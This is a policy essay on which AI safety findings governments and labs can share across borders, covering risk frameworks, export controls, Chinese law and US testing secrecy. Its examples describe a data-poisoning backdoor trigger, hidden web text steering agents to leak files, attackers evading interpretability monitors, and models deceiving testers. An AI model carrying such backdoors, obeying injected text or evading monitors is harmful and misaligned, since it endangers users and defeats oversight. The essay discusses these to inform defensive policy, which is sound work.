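*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use this measurement, paying only for projects whose correlation with capability falls below a set threshold. A government could adopt a similar threshold for sharing, but it needs to know whether a method that raises a model's safety score would also make the model more capable. A high correlation shows the reverse, that a developer can raise the safety score by building a more capable model. RLHF improved both safety scores and capability, but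 a high correlation doesn't prove that every method aimed at the same test will do so.

A safety finding can also do harm without any spillover into capabilities. A technique that makes a model obey its operator works for any operator, so *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers briefly assess whether their methods could help malicious users. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) are concerned about misuse by governments. The training that makes a model refuse to give bomb-making instructions can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann don't want to halt alignment research, but a democracy that gives a better refusal method to an authoritarian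 rival should expect the rival to use it for censorship as well as safety.

### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues ask what could go wrong when rivals work together on a given subject, rather than looking for pure safety research. They group the dangers mentioned earlier into four risks.

If joint safety research advances capabilities in general, it will concern a state that had hoped to keep those gains to itself. Sufficiently dangerous gains could be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone. The leading state will worry most about helping its rival catch up, whether by sharing results or by giving it access to staff and equipment. The research may also expose secrets that aren't about AI. For example, to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail. A hostile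 partner could also misuse shared computers or tamper with shared software.

They graded each risk for four areas that governments or researchers have proposed for cooperation:

| Area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Advances the rival's | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
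| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Checking the claim doesn't improve the model, and the parties can agree beforehand which properties to check. The main danger is that designing the checks may require sharing details of each side's chips or data centres. A partner could also build a hidden flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

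Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how a developer should assess risks before releasing a model. They get the best grades because writing one mostly means recording what all parties already know. The remaining risk is political, since states and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors who promoted international telecommunications standards that suited them, then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China. But they regard this as the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

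Infrastructure ranges from testing software to a shared computing centre. A computing centre built for safety experiments can also train a more capable model, or one designed to do harm. However, partners who share a centre are more likely to notice if one of them misuses it.

Evaluations only measure a system, but their methods can be used to improve it. Testers look for ways to bring out a model's best performance. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks so much that some developers now build the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to create that ability by letting them measure their progress. Tests for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons draw on expert knowledge that states keep secret.

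Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but they do not advise rivals to avoid the other two areas. They chose not to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their grades cover only the risks of sharing. Protocols may be low-risk partly because they contain little that is new. A state that shared only protocols might do little to make its rival's most advanced systems safer, unless the rival had been neglecting well-known precautions. Evaluations carry more risk, but they can reveal a danger that the rival has missed.

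### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, starts from the benefits. She advises the British and American institutes on what to send to the other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Sharing is worth considering if it would build trust, strengthen other institutes or help governments agree on risks. She then asks two questions about the information:

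1. Could it include sensitive proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it help capability research or increase national security risks, for example through misuse?

She sorts the institutes' information into three tiers based on the two answers. If both are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is uncertain, they should decide case by case.

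| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" (share by default) | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" (decide case by case) | Early research results, risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust" (withhold by default) | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

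The first question protects the institutes' supply of information, because a developer might stop cooperating if its secrets reached a competitor through the Network. For the same reason, the timing of a test result can change its tier. Competitors may learn what is coming from a score shared before a model's release, but once the model is out they can test it themselves.

Both frameworks are easiest to apply to broad categories, but an official usually has to decide about a particular file. Four examples show how much the details matter.

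### A test for biological weapons

Suppose an institute has built a test of whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Its file on the test contains a description of the skills tested, the questions with experts' answers, the prompts that drew the strongest performance from the model, and the scores.

Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of evaluations exposing sensitive information as moderate, largely because of weapons tests. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the grey area. But by her own test, the institute should withhold the prompts for extracting help with a pathogen and the experts' answers, because leaked prompts would clearly aid misuse.

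A simple threshold based on correlation with capability would wrongly approve the biological-weapons test, which was about as far from tracking capability as a test could be in Ren and colleagues' results. The threshold would catch research that makes models better in general but miss a set of questions that is dangerous in itself.

The institute could still release the description of the skills, since evaluation standards are in Thurnherr's lowest-risk tier. A rival with its own biologists could then write its own questions. This would take time and money, and the two countries' scores would not be directly comparable, but neither country would have to reveal what its weapons experts know.

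### A method for reading a model's internals

Interpretability research aims to explain what happens inside a model. It could help testers catch a model that hides its intentions, but neither framework has a category for this research, and Ren and colleagues did not measure it.

There is evidence that safety research can spill over into capability. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect when Google's Gemma 3 was probably making something up. They then used similar probes to reward the model for withdrawing or correcting such claims. With the probes running alongside it, the new model was 58% less likely to make things up than the original. Its scores on standard tests held steady, and the probes were about 90 times cheaper per reward than the checks they were trained to imitate.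 Most of the improvement came from flagging and correcting claims as the model wrote, and only 10 of the 58 points came from the model itself inventing less.

A developer would want this as much for its customers as for safety. The reward, which takes few resources to produce, may contribute more to capabilities, because Prasad and colleagues present it as a way to train models on other tasks where checking an answer takes many resources.

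Spillover can also happen through ideas. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a language-model design from 2022 whose creators drew on an interpretability study by Anthropic. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples part of the computation in the standard design, but only slightly more than doubles it in H3. The post's author doubted that H3 would become the leading design or make powerful AI arrive much sooner, but became more worried about publishing interpretability research.

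Safety research can also help attackers. If a developer's monitor checks for certain patterns inside a model, an attacker who knows the patterns can write inputs that avoid them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point but rejects restrictions on the research. It recommends that developers combine several different safeguards and test them against attackers who know how all of them work.

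Under Bucknall and colleagues' four risks, a general interpretability method could advance everyone's capabilities, but it would expose few secrets if the institute developed it on an open-weight model. The method falls in the grey area of Thurnherr's questions because nobody can be sure whether it will help capability research. The evidence so far favours sharing it, since the known capability gains are modest and a rival's universities could probably reproduce it. The case for sharing is weaker for the list of patterns that a working monitor relies on, because a rival can build its own monitor without the list, while an attacker could use it to evade the original monitor more easily.

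### A way to poison training data

Developers train models on text from the internet. An attacker can poison this data by planting text that will make any model trained on it misbehave. Interference with public text can also affect foreign models unintentionally. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored themselves when asked questions in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the available text.

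Suppose an institute discovers that a few hundred planted web pages can make a model drop its safeguards whenever it reads a certain phrase. This finding has almost no spillover, because it doesn't make anyone's model more capable. It would count as "pure safety" if the term only means research with little spillover, but it would also show attackers how to disable a model's safeguards.

Thurnherr's second question identifies the problem, and under her test the finding would not be shared with the Network. The result is less clear under Bucknall and colleagues' scheme. Their fourth risk covers opportunities for harm, but their examples involve a partner's actions within a joint project, such as tampering with shared software. A partner who learned the recipe could use it years later against a model unrelated to the project.

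But secrecy also leaves foreign developers exposed, because developers in many countries collect text from the same websites and one attacker could affect them all. The institute could warn them that the weakness exists and give them a filter for suspicious pages, while withholding the exact wording and number of pages needed for an attack. A skilled attacker might learn something from the filter, but a partial warning is probably still better than silence if developers can act on it quickly.

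### A definition of "incident"

Both frameworks support sharing a definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues treat it as a protocol, with minimal risk in every category, and Thurnherr puts it in the tier to share by default. A definition has to settle how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to cause it. Answering those questions doesn't require anyone to disclose secret details of a model.

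The difficulty is agreeing on a definition. The British tests of July 2026 caused no known harm, so a definition that required damage would exclude them, even though other testers needed to know about them. A state whose companies have frequent near misses may prefer such a definition. Negotiators who want to try a definition on real cases may also need records that belong in a higher tier, since Thurnherr would withhold detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

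### Where the two schemes disagree

The frameworks appear to conflict most directly over infrastructure. Thurnherr would share evaluation infrastructure by default, while Bucknall and colleagues rate infrastructure as one of the two harder areas. Thurnherr is one of those colleagues, so a deep disagreement would be odd, and the difference is mostly one of scope. Her example is Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Bucknall and colleagues use a broader category that also includes shared computing centres, and they say that Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart probably do not expose sensitive information.

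They differ more seriously over verification. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the best subjects for rivals to cooperate on. Thurnherr's tiers omit it, and her first question could rule some of it out, because a device that checks how a chip is being used may depend on the chip maker's trade secrets. By her test, one clear yes is enough to keep those details from the Network. Bucknall and colleagues see the same danger but rate it minimal to moderate, partly because some proposed devices would work without such details.

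Whether to share an item also depends on the recipient. Thurnherr asks what would happen if information leaked from a group of cooperating institutes, but a rival that is itself a recipient gets the information without a leak. An item that was in the grey area because a rival might eventually obtain it should therefore move up a tier, unless the sender would accept the rival having it immediately. A sender can easily accept this for definitions and standards, but often not for detailed evaluation methods.

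| Finding | By the four risks | By the two questions, within the Network | Part most suitable for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons test | Moderate risk of exposing secrets | Withhold prompts and answers | List of skills to test |
| Interpretability method | Some risk of advancing capabilities | Case by case | General method, without a live monitor's settings |
| Data-poisoning result | Openings for harm, outside the examples given | Withhold | Warning and filter |
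| Incident definition | Minimal | Share | All of it |

The last column is a judgement that neither framework makes for these particular findings.

### Coarse categories and ageing labels

One objection to both schemes is that their categories are too broad. "Evaluations" includes both a test for biased job references and a test for nerve agents. Thurnherr accepts the objection and recommends finer categories, which would leave fewer items marked unclear. But even with finer categories, officials would still need to use judgement, because a single file can contain parts from every tier. It would be more practical for them to ask the two questions of each part separately and send the parts that pass, instead of withholding the whole file because of its most sensitive page. This takes expert time, which small institutes lack.

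Classifications also go out of date. The prompt "think step by step" was once a valuable way to bring out a model's abilities, but withholding it now would protect nothing. Ren and colleagues found that some older robustness tests now mostly track capability, though they may once have measured something distinct from it. They expect the properties that count as safety to keep changing as models improve.

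Other findings become more dangerous with time. A prompt that extracts nothing useful about pathogens from today's freely available models might work on next year's. In hacking, the best open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is similar in biology, an evaluation method harmless to publish in January could be risky by summer.

The tier that suits a piece of information can also change as institutions change. Thurnherr notes that her advice depends on who belongs to the Network and on the institutes' need for companies' goodwill. If Parliament gives the British institute the inspection powers the government proposed in October 2026, the institute will have less reason to fear that a developer will cut off its access. Some information could then move down a tier, although it would still be commercially sensitive.

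A government can later release a finding that it wrongly withheld, but it cannot take back a file that a rival already has. This favours caution with attack recipes and weapons tests. It does not justify indefinite secrecy for everything in the grey area, where a finding may lose its value to other countries long before anyone reviews the decision to withhold it. If each refusal had to be reviewed regularly, perhaps every six months, officials would have to check whether the danger still exists.

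## Secrecy for reasons of national security

An official may break the law by sending a finding abroad, even after judging that it is safe to share. The United States and China both have rules against sending certain kinds of information abroad. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with AI in mind, so whether one applies to a safety finding often depends on who made the finding and whether they intend to publish it.

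### Classification in the United States

Classification is the strictest American tool. Under a 2009 executive order, an official can classify information that the government owns or controls if it concerns a listed subject and the official can describe how its release could damage national security. The subjects include weapons of mass destruction, weak points in infrastructure, and scientific matters that relate to security.

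CAISI's test results meet the condition of government control. What a company discovers by studying its own model with its own money normally does not, although officials can classify what they write about it. The order forbids them to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials obey this rule, because they can't see the classified documents.

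A government can still share a classified finding with another government. The United States gives classified information to close intelligence partners such as Britain, on condition that they don't pass it on without permission. A British official who learned of a flaw in an AI model this way could not warn a Japanese official without American permission, even if Japanese ministries were using the same model.

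### Export controls and the letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing such information abroad is an export. The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. A company may therefore need a licence to show certain source code to a Chinese engineer in California.

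Few safety findings are on the department's list of controlled technologies, but sending one abroad can still require a licence, depending on the recipient. Americans need a licence to send almost anything to the foreign organisations on the department's Entity List. The department added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. An American company could therefore need a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished method for making Z.ai's models safer, even if the method is harmless.

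On 12 June 2026 the department applied these rules to the use of a model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut them all off.

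The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the rules fitted model weights best. Customers who query the model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful about the wider ban. Users see answers but never the source code, and the department had written in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers.

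The department soon exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. It dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. If the controls had still been in force in late July, Britain's testers would have needed an exemption or an American licence to include Mythos 5 in the exercise that went wrong.

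### The exemption for open research

Export rules generally stop applying to a finding once it is published. The principle goes back to the early 1980s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting open research at universities. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The term covers basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, if the government needs to control such work at a university or laboratory it funds, it does so through classification.

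The export rules contain a matching exemption for research that a team intends to publish, provided the team has not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore work on such a project in an American laboratory, and the team can discuss the results with colleagues in Beijing before the paper appears.

The exemption is less helpful to a team that wants to release only part of a finding, because the technical details it keeps confidential can fall under the export rules. In the data-poisoning example, an American company could publish its warning and filter freely. But if it held back the attack recipe, it might need a licence to show it to a Chinese developer whose models were exposed. The law treats full publication more leniently than careful private disclosure, although private disclosure might be safer.

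A narrower exception covers work on standards. Since 2022, American companies have been allowed to share less sensitive technology with organisations on the Entity List when writing technical standards intended for publication. This could cover some of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider the safest subject for cooperation between rivals.

### American rules aimed at China

The Wolf Amendment is a clause that the US Congress has put in spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House office that advises the president on science from using their money to work bilaterally with China, unless Congress authorises the work or the agency certifies in advance that it poses no security risk. In 2011, Congress's auditors found that the White House office had broken the rule by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials. The clause does not name the Commerce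 Department, so it does not stop the department's AI centre, CAISI, from meeting a Chinese institute.

The other measure is the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and on 13 December the two governments extended it for five years but narrowed it to basic research between government bodies, with stronger terms on researchers' safety and access to data. The State Department excluded critical and emerging technologies. The February 2024 version of the American list of those technologies includes AI, and specifically technologies for improving AI safety. CAISSI and a Chinese laboratory therefore can't rely on the agreement for a joint safety project, though universities and companies can still make their own arrangements within the export rules.

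### China's rules

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, ranks data by the harm its loss could do to the state. "Core data" concerns national security and the foundations of the economy, and gets the strictest protection. A Chinese organisation generally has to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data", the next category down, abroad. Illegal export can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. In March 2024, regulators eased the system by exempting data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal or important data. They also told organisations not to treat data as important unless an authority had identified it as such.

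A method written up for a journal should therefore pass easily, but the records behind a safety test might not if they contain users' conversations or describe how an AI system behaved inside a bank or power company.

China's state-secrets law covers scientific and technological secrets and has three levels of classification, like the American system. The revision that took effect in May 2024 added "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but would still cause harm if disclosed. The category is vague, so a researcher at a state laboratory who is unsure whether it covers a test result has a strong reason not to share it.

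The third rule covers flaws in software and hardware. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Anyone else who finds a flaw may not publish it before a fix exists, unless the maker has agreed and they have reported it to the authorities. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

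A company can still be penalized for reporting a flaw to a foreign maker first. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used by much of the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. This was normal practice among security researchers, and the 2021 rule only encouraged outside finders to inform the ministry. The ministry nevertheless suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not reporting the flaw promptly.

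The two-day rule also gives the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws that it could exploit. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares its reports with bodies connected to China's intelligence service. A foreign developer that warns a Chinese company of a weakness should assume that the Chinese government will know within two days, while users remain exposed.

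### One finding in both systems

Suppose testers discover that text hidden on a web page can make AI agents send a user's private files to a stranger, and that the trick works on both a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one. Whether the discovery is kept secret depends largely on who makes it.

| Finder | Telling the two developers | Telling a foreign national institute | Publishing |
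|---|---|---|---|
| American university, planning to publish everything | Free to do so | Free to do so | Free to do so |
| American company, keeping the attack text confidential | May need a licence for the Chinese developer | May need a licence, depending on the country | Free to publish, with or without the attack text |
| CAISSI | Officials decide, and may classify | Officials decide, most easily for an ally | Officials decide |
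| Chinese laboratory | Allowed, including the American developer | Forbidden until the flaw is public | Normally only after a fix |

The last row assumes that China's flaw rule covers a model that hidden text can manipulate. The rule applies to "network products", a term broad enough to include an AI agent, but it was written with conventional software flaws in mind.

In a good outcome, the university warns both developers and publishes once they have fixed their models. The Chinese developer has to tell the ministry within two days, so the Chinese state learns of the flaw before the American public does. If the Chinese laboratory finds the flaw first, it can warn the American developer but not CAISI or the British institute. Both institutes would then depend on the American developer to pass on the warning.

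The worst outcome is that both governments find the flaw and each keeps it secret, believing the other does not know. Users in both countries remain exposed, and each government may be tempted to use the flaw against the other.

### How CAISSI stopped publishing model reports

The centre, then called CAISI, was still publishing reports in May 2026. It released one on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. That month it also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. The public had seen results from only a few of them.

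On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and need only consult CAISI's parent agency.

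A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre in November, so this second-hand explanation for the pause is the main one on record.

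Congress took an interest in both funding and publication. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, twice its current budget. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

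The next day, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had steered American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He accepted the security concerns, including theft of technology by adversaries and deliberate poisoning of data. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

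Publication had not stopped completely. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model's general ability as level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

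NIST, the parent agency, also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on evaluations, open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

All the models assessed in these later publications are Chinese. The text of the Kimi K3 report gives the average scores of the strongest American models without naming them. The centre last published assessments devoted to an American model in late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The June order thus reinforced an existing gap, and nobody outside the government can say which reports the pause held back.

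Preventing misuse does not explain this pattern well. The Kimi K3 report described the hacking ability of a model that anyone would soon be able to download, and the testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A similar report on a closed American model would be less useful to criminals, because the developer can block them. Protecting American companies or a lead over China explains the pattern better, as does a duty of confidentiality to developers who volunteered their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

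Defenders of classified testing reasonably argue that it gives agencies time to examine a model's offensive and defensive uses before the model spreads, and gives critical infrastructure companies time to prepare. Secret tests also stay useful for longer, because a developer cannot train its model on the questions. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems creates a target for hackers.

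The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubted that the agencies could do the work well, because CISA had lost a third of its staff and the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks. It also said it was unclear who would decide if testers and a developer disagreed at the end of the 30 days. Publication would have let outside experts catch some of an overstretched agency's mistakes.

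Even the rules of the new process are partly secret. In September, the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the testing framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A foreign government that wanted to run comparable tests would not know all the rules it had to match.

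### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

The clearest case for withholding a result came from tests of unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first informed the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

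The public had learned of the discoveries in pieces. On 30 November, Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged a faster move to that newer encryption and referred to private disclosures by AI companies. Many people connected the two events. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described how the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of bitcoin plunged.

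Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the finding was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was unrelated to Anthropic's paper. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). British officials could correct the public confusion without being able to explain the finding.

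Secrecy did less harm here than it usually would because the remedy was already public. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Beijing could start switching to them without knowing how the attack works. A flawed new AI model seldom has a published replacement, and a developer would need many more details to repair the flaw.

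Even so, organisations without the details can't tell how urgently to act. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC, the British cybersecurity centre, also advised urgent action but referred organisations to its existing timelines, which run to 2035 in the 2025 version. A British hospital can't know whether the companies are being cautious or the timelines are now too slow. China's position is harder still, because its national standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves, a family of methods also common in the West. Nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses affect that family. If they do, Chinese users may be exposed.

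### How long a secret is worth keeping

The two companies' separate discoveries are evidence that the finding is correct and that a third team could reach it. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that other countries have research laboratories, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Secrecy loses value as the chance grows that a hostile group has found the same weakness. If that chance is 5% each month, it reaches about 30% over the seven months from early December to the end of June 2027. At 10% a month, it reaches about 52%. Both monthly rates are invented, but they show why the companies' secrecy makes sense only alongside a rapid repair. Each month of silence protects the users who are switching but increases the risk to those who have not been told how urgent the switch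 is.

Secrecy can also damage trust. In the 1970s, the IBM team that designed an American encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. The secrecy protected users, but because the team could not explain their design, outsiders suspected for years that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the same method around 1990 and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. A government that gives a rival a safety tool and refuses to explain it should expect the same suspicion, even if the tool is sound.

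A secret kept for advantage can do more direct harm. According to former officials, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. In May, attackers built the tool into WannaCry, a malicious program that disabled more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Many of the victims had not installed the fix. If the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier, it would have lost a means of spying, but the victims would have had years longer to repair their systems.

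When a test reveals a new way to attack AI systems, an AI agency with both defensive and offensive duties must choose whether to disclose the flaw or exploit it. China's flaw rule puts its ministry in that position by law. The American order of June 2026 does something similar by giving the NSA, which also spies on foreign computers, the leading role in judging which models are dangerous. Foreign governments have reason to wonder whether such an agency will tell them about the flaws it finds.

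There is a strong case for keeping instructions for an attack secret while defenders repair their systems, but a much weaker one for classifying a released model's general score. Fewer people can recheck a classified result, so a mistake like the faulty prompts in Britain's July exercise may go uncorrected for longer.

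## Secrecy for commercial reasons

A government can classify or publish only what it knows, and AI companies know far more about their models than any government does. A developer has the training records, the unreleased models and the notes its staff write when something goes wrong. It also sees how millions of customers use and misuse a model after release. A national institute may have a few weeks to test the same model, through a connection that the developer controls.

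Developers keep some of this information secret for commercial reasons even when it bears directly on safety. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI thought this reasoning might one day show when a model was manipulating its users, but it gave customers only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Other leading developers now hide their models' raw reasoning too, so an outside tester without special access lacks some of the best evidence.

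### How institutes get access

Most institutes have to ask companies for access to their models. The American centre signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them, according to Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under federal law, an official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year, and the freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure.

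Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself, if necessary with access to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission officials must protect trade secrets, but the Act lets them share confidential information with a foreign regulator that has signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. A foreign testing institute with no regulatory powers may not qualify.

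Thurnherr warns that an institute whose access depends on companies' goodwill may lose that access if it shares results abroad too freely. It could not easily recover the lost information, because it cannot compel disclosure and often doesn't know what to ask for. Companies might also stop helping it write standards. Even after a model's release, an institute can damage the relationship by sharing detailed results without the developer's agreement. The foreign partner that received those results then loses the later ones that the institute could have passed on.

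An institute could avoid this by agreeing with the developer on how results will be shared before a test begins. Companies have some reason to agree, since Thurnherr points out that institutes with common methods would make fewer conflicting demands on them. But if the terms require the developer to approve each release, it can block unfavorable results.

In the United States, companies may now know more about official testing than allied governments do. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to reveal its framework for vetting models only to selected companies.

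### Trade secrets, copying and lawsuits

American law protects a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it value and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Many safety methods qualify. For example, a filter that stops attackers without annoying ordinary customers is a selling point that competitors would like to have. A company can show the filter to an institute under a confidentiality agreement and keep its protection. If the institute forwards the details to a dozen foreign bodies and one of them leaks, the company may lose that protection permanently.

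Companies also fear distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Full transcripts of safety tests contain such answers. The marketing article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reported that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were exchanging methods for detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. Their closest cooperation is therefore partly a defence against the same developers who would need their safety findings to reduce risk in China.

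Liability discourages honesty even within a company. If a model causes a harm that engineers had warned about, the victims' lawyers will ask for the warning and use it to show that the company knew, so a cautious company lawyer may advise staff to write less down. Congress removed some of this risk for cybersecurity in 2015, when it gave companies that exchanged information about cyber threats protection from many lawsuits. It let the law lapse in October 2025, then revived it temporarily. The law would not cover many AI failures anyway. For example, a model that deceives its testers is not a cyber threat in the ordinary sense.

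### Competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

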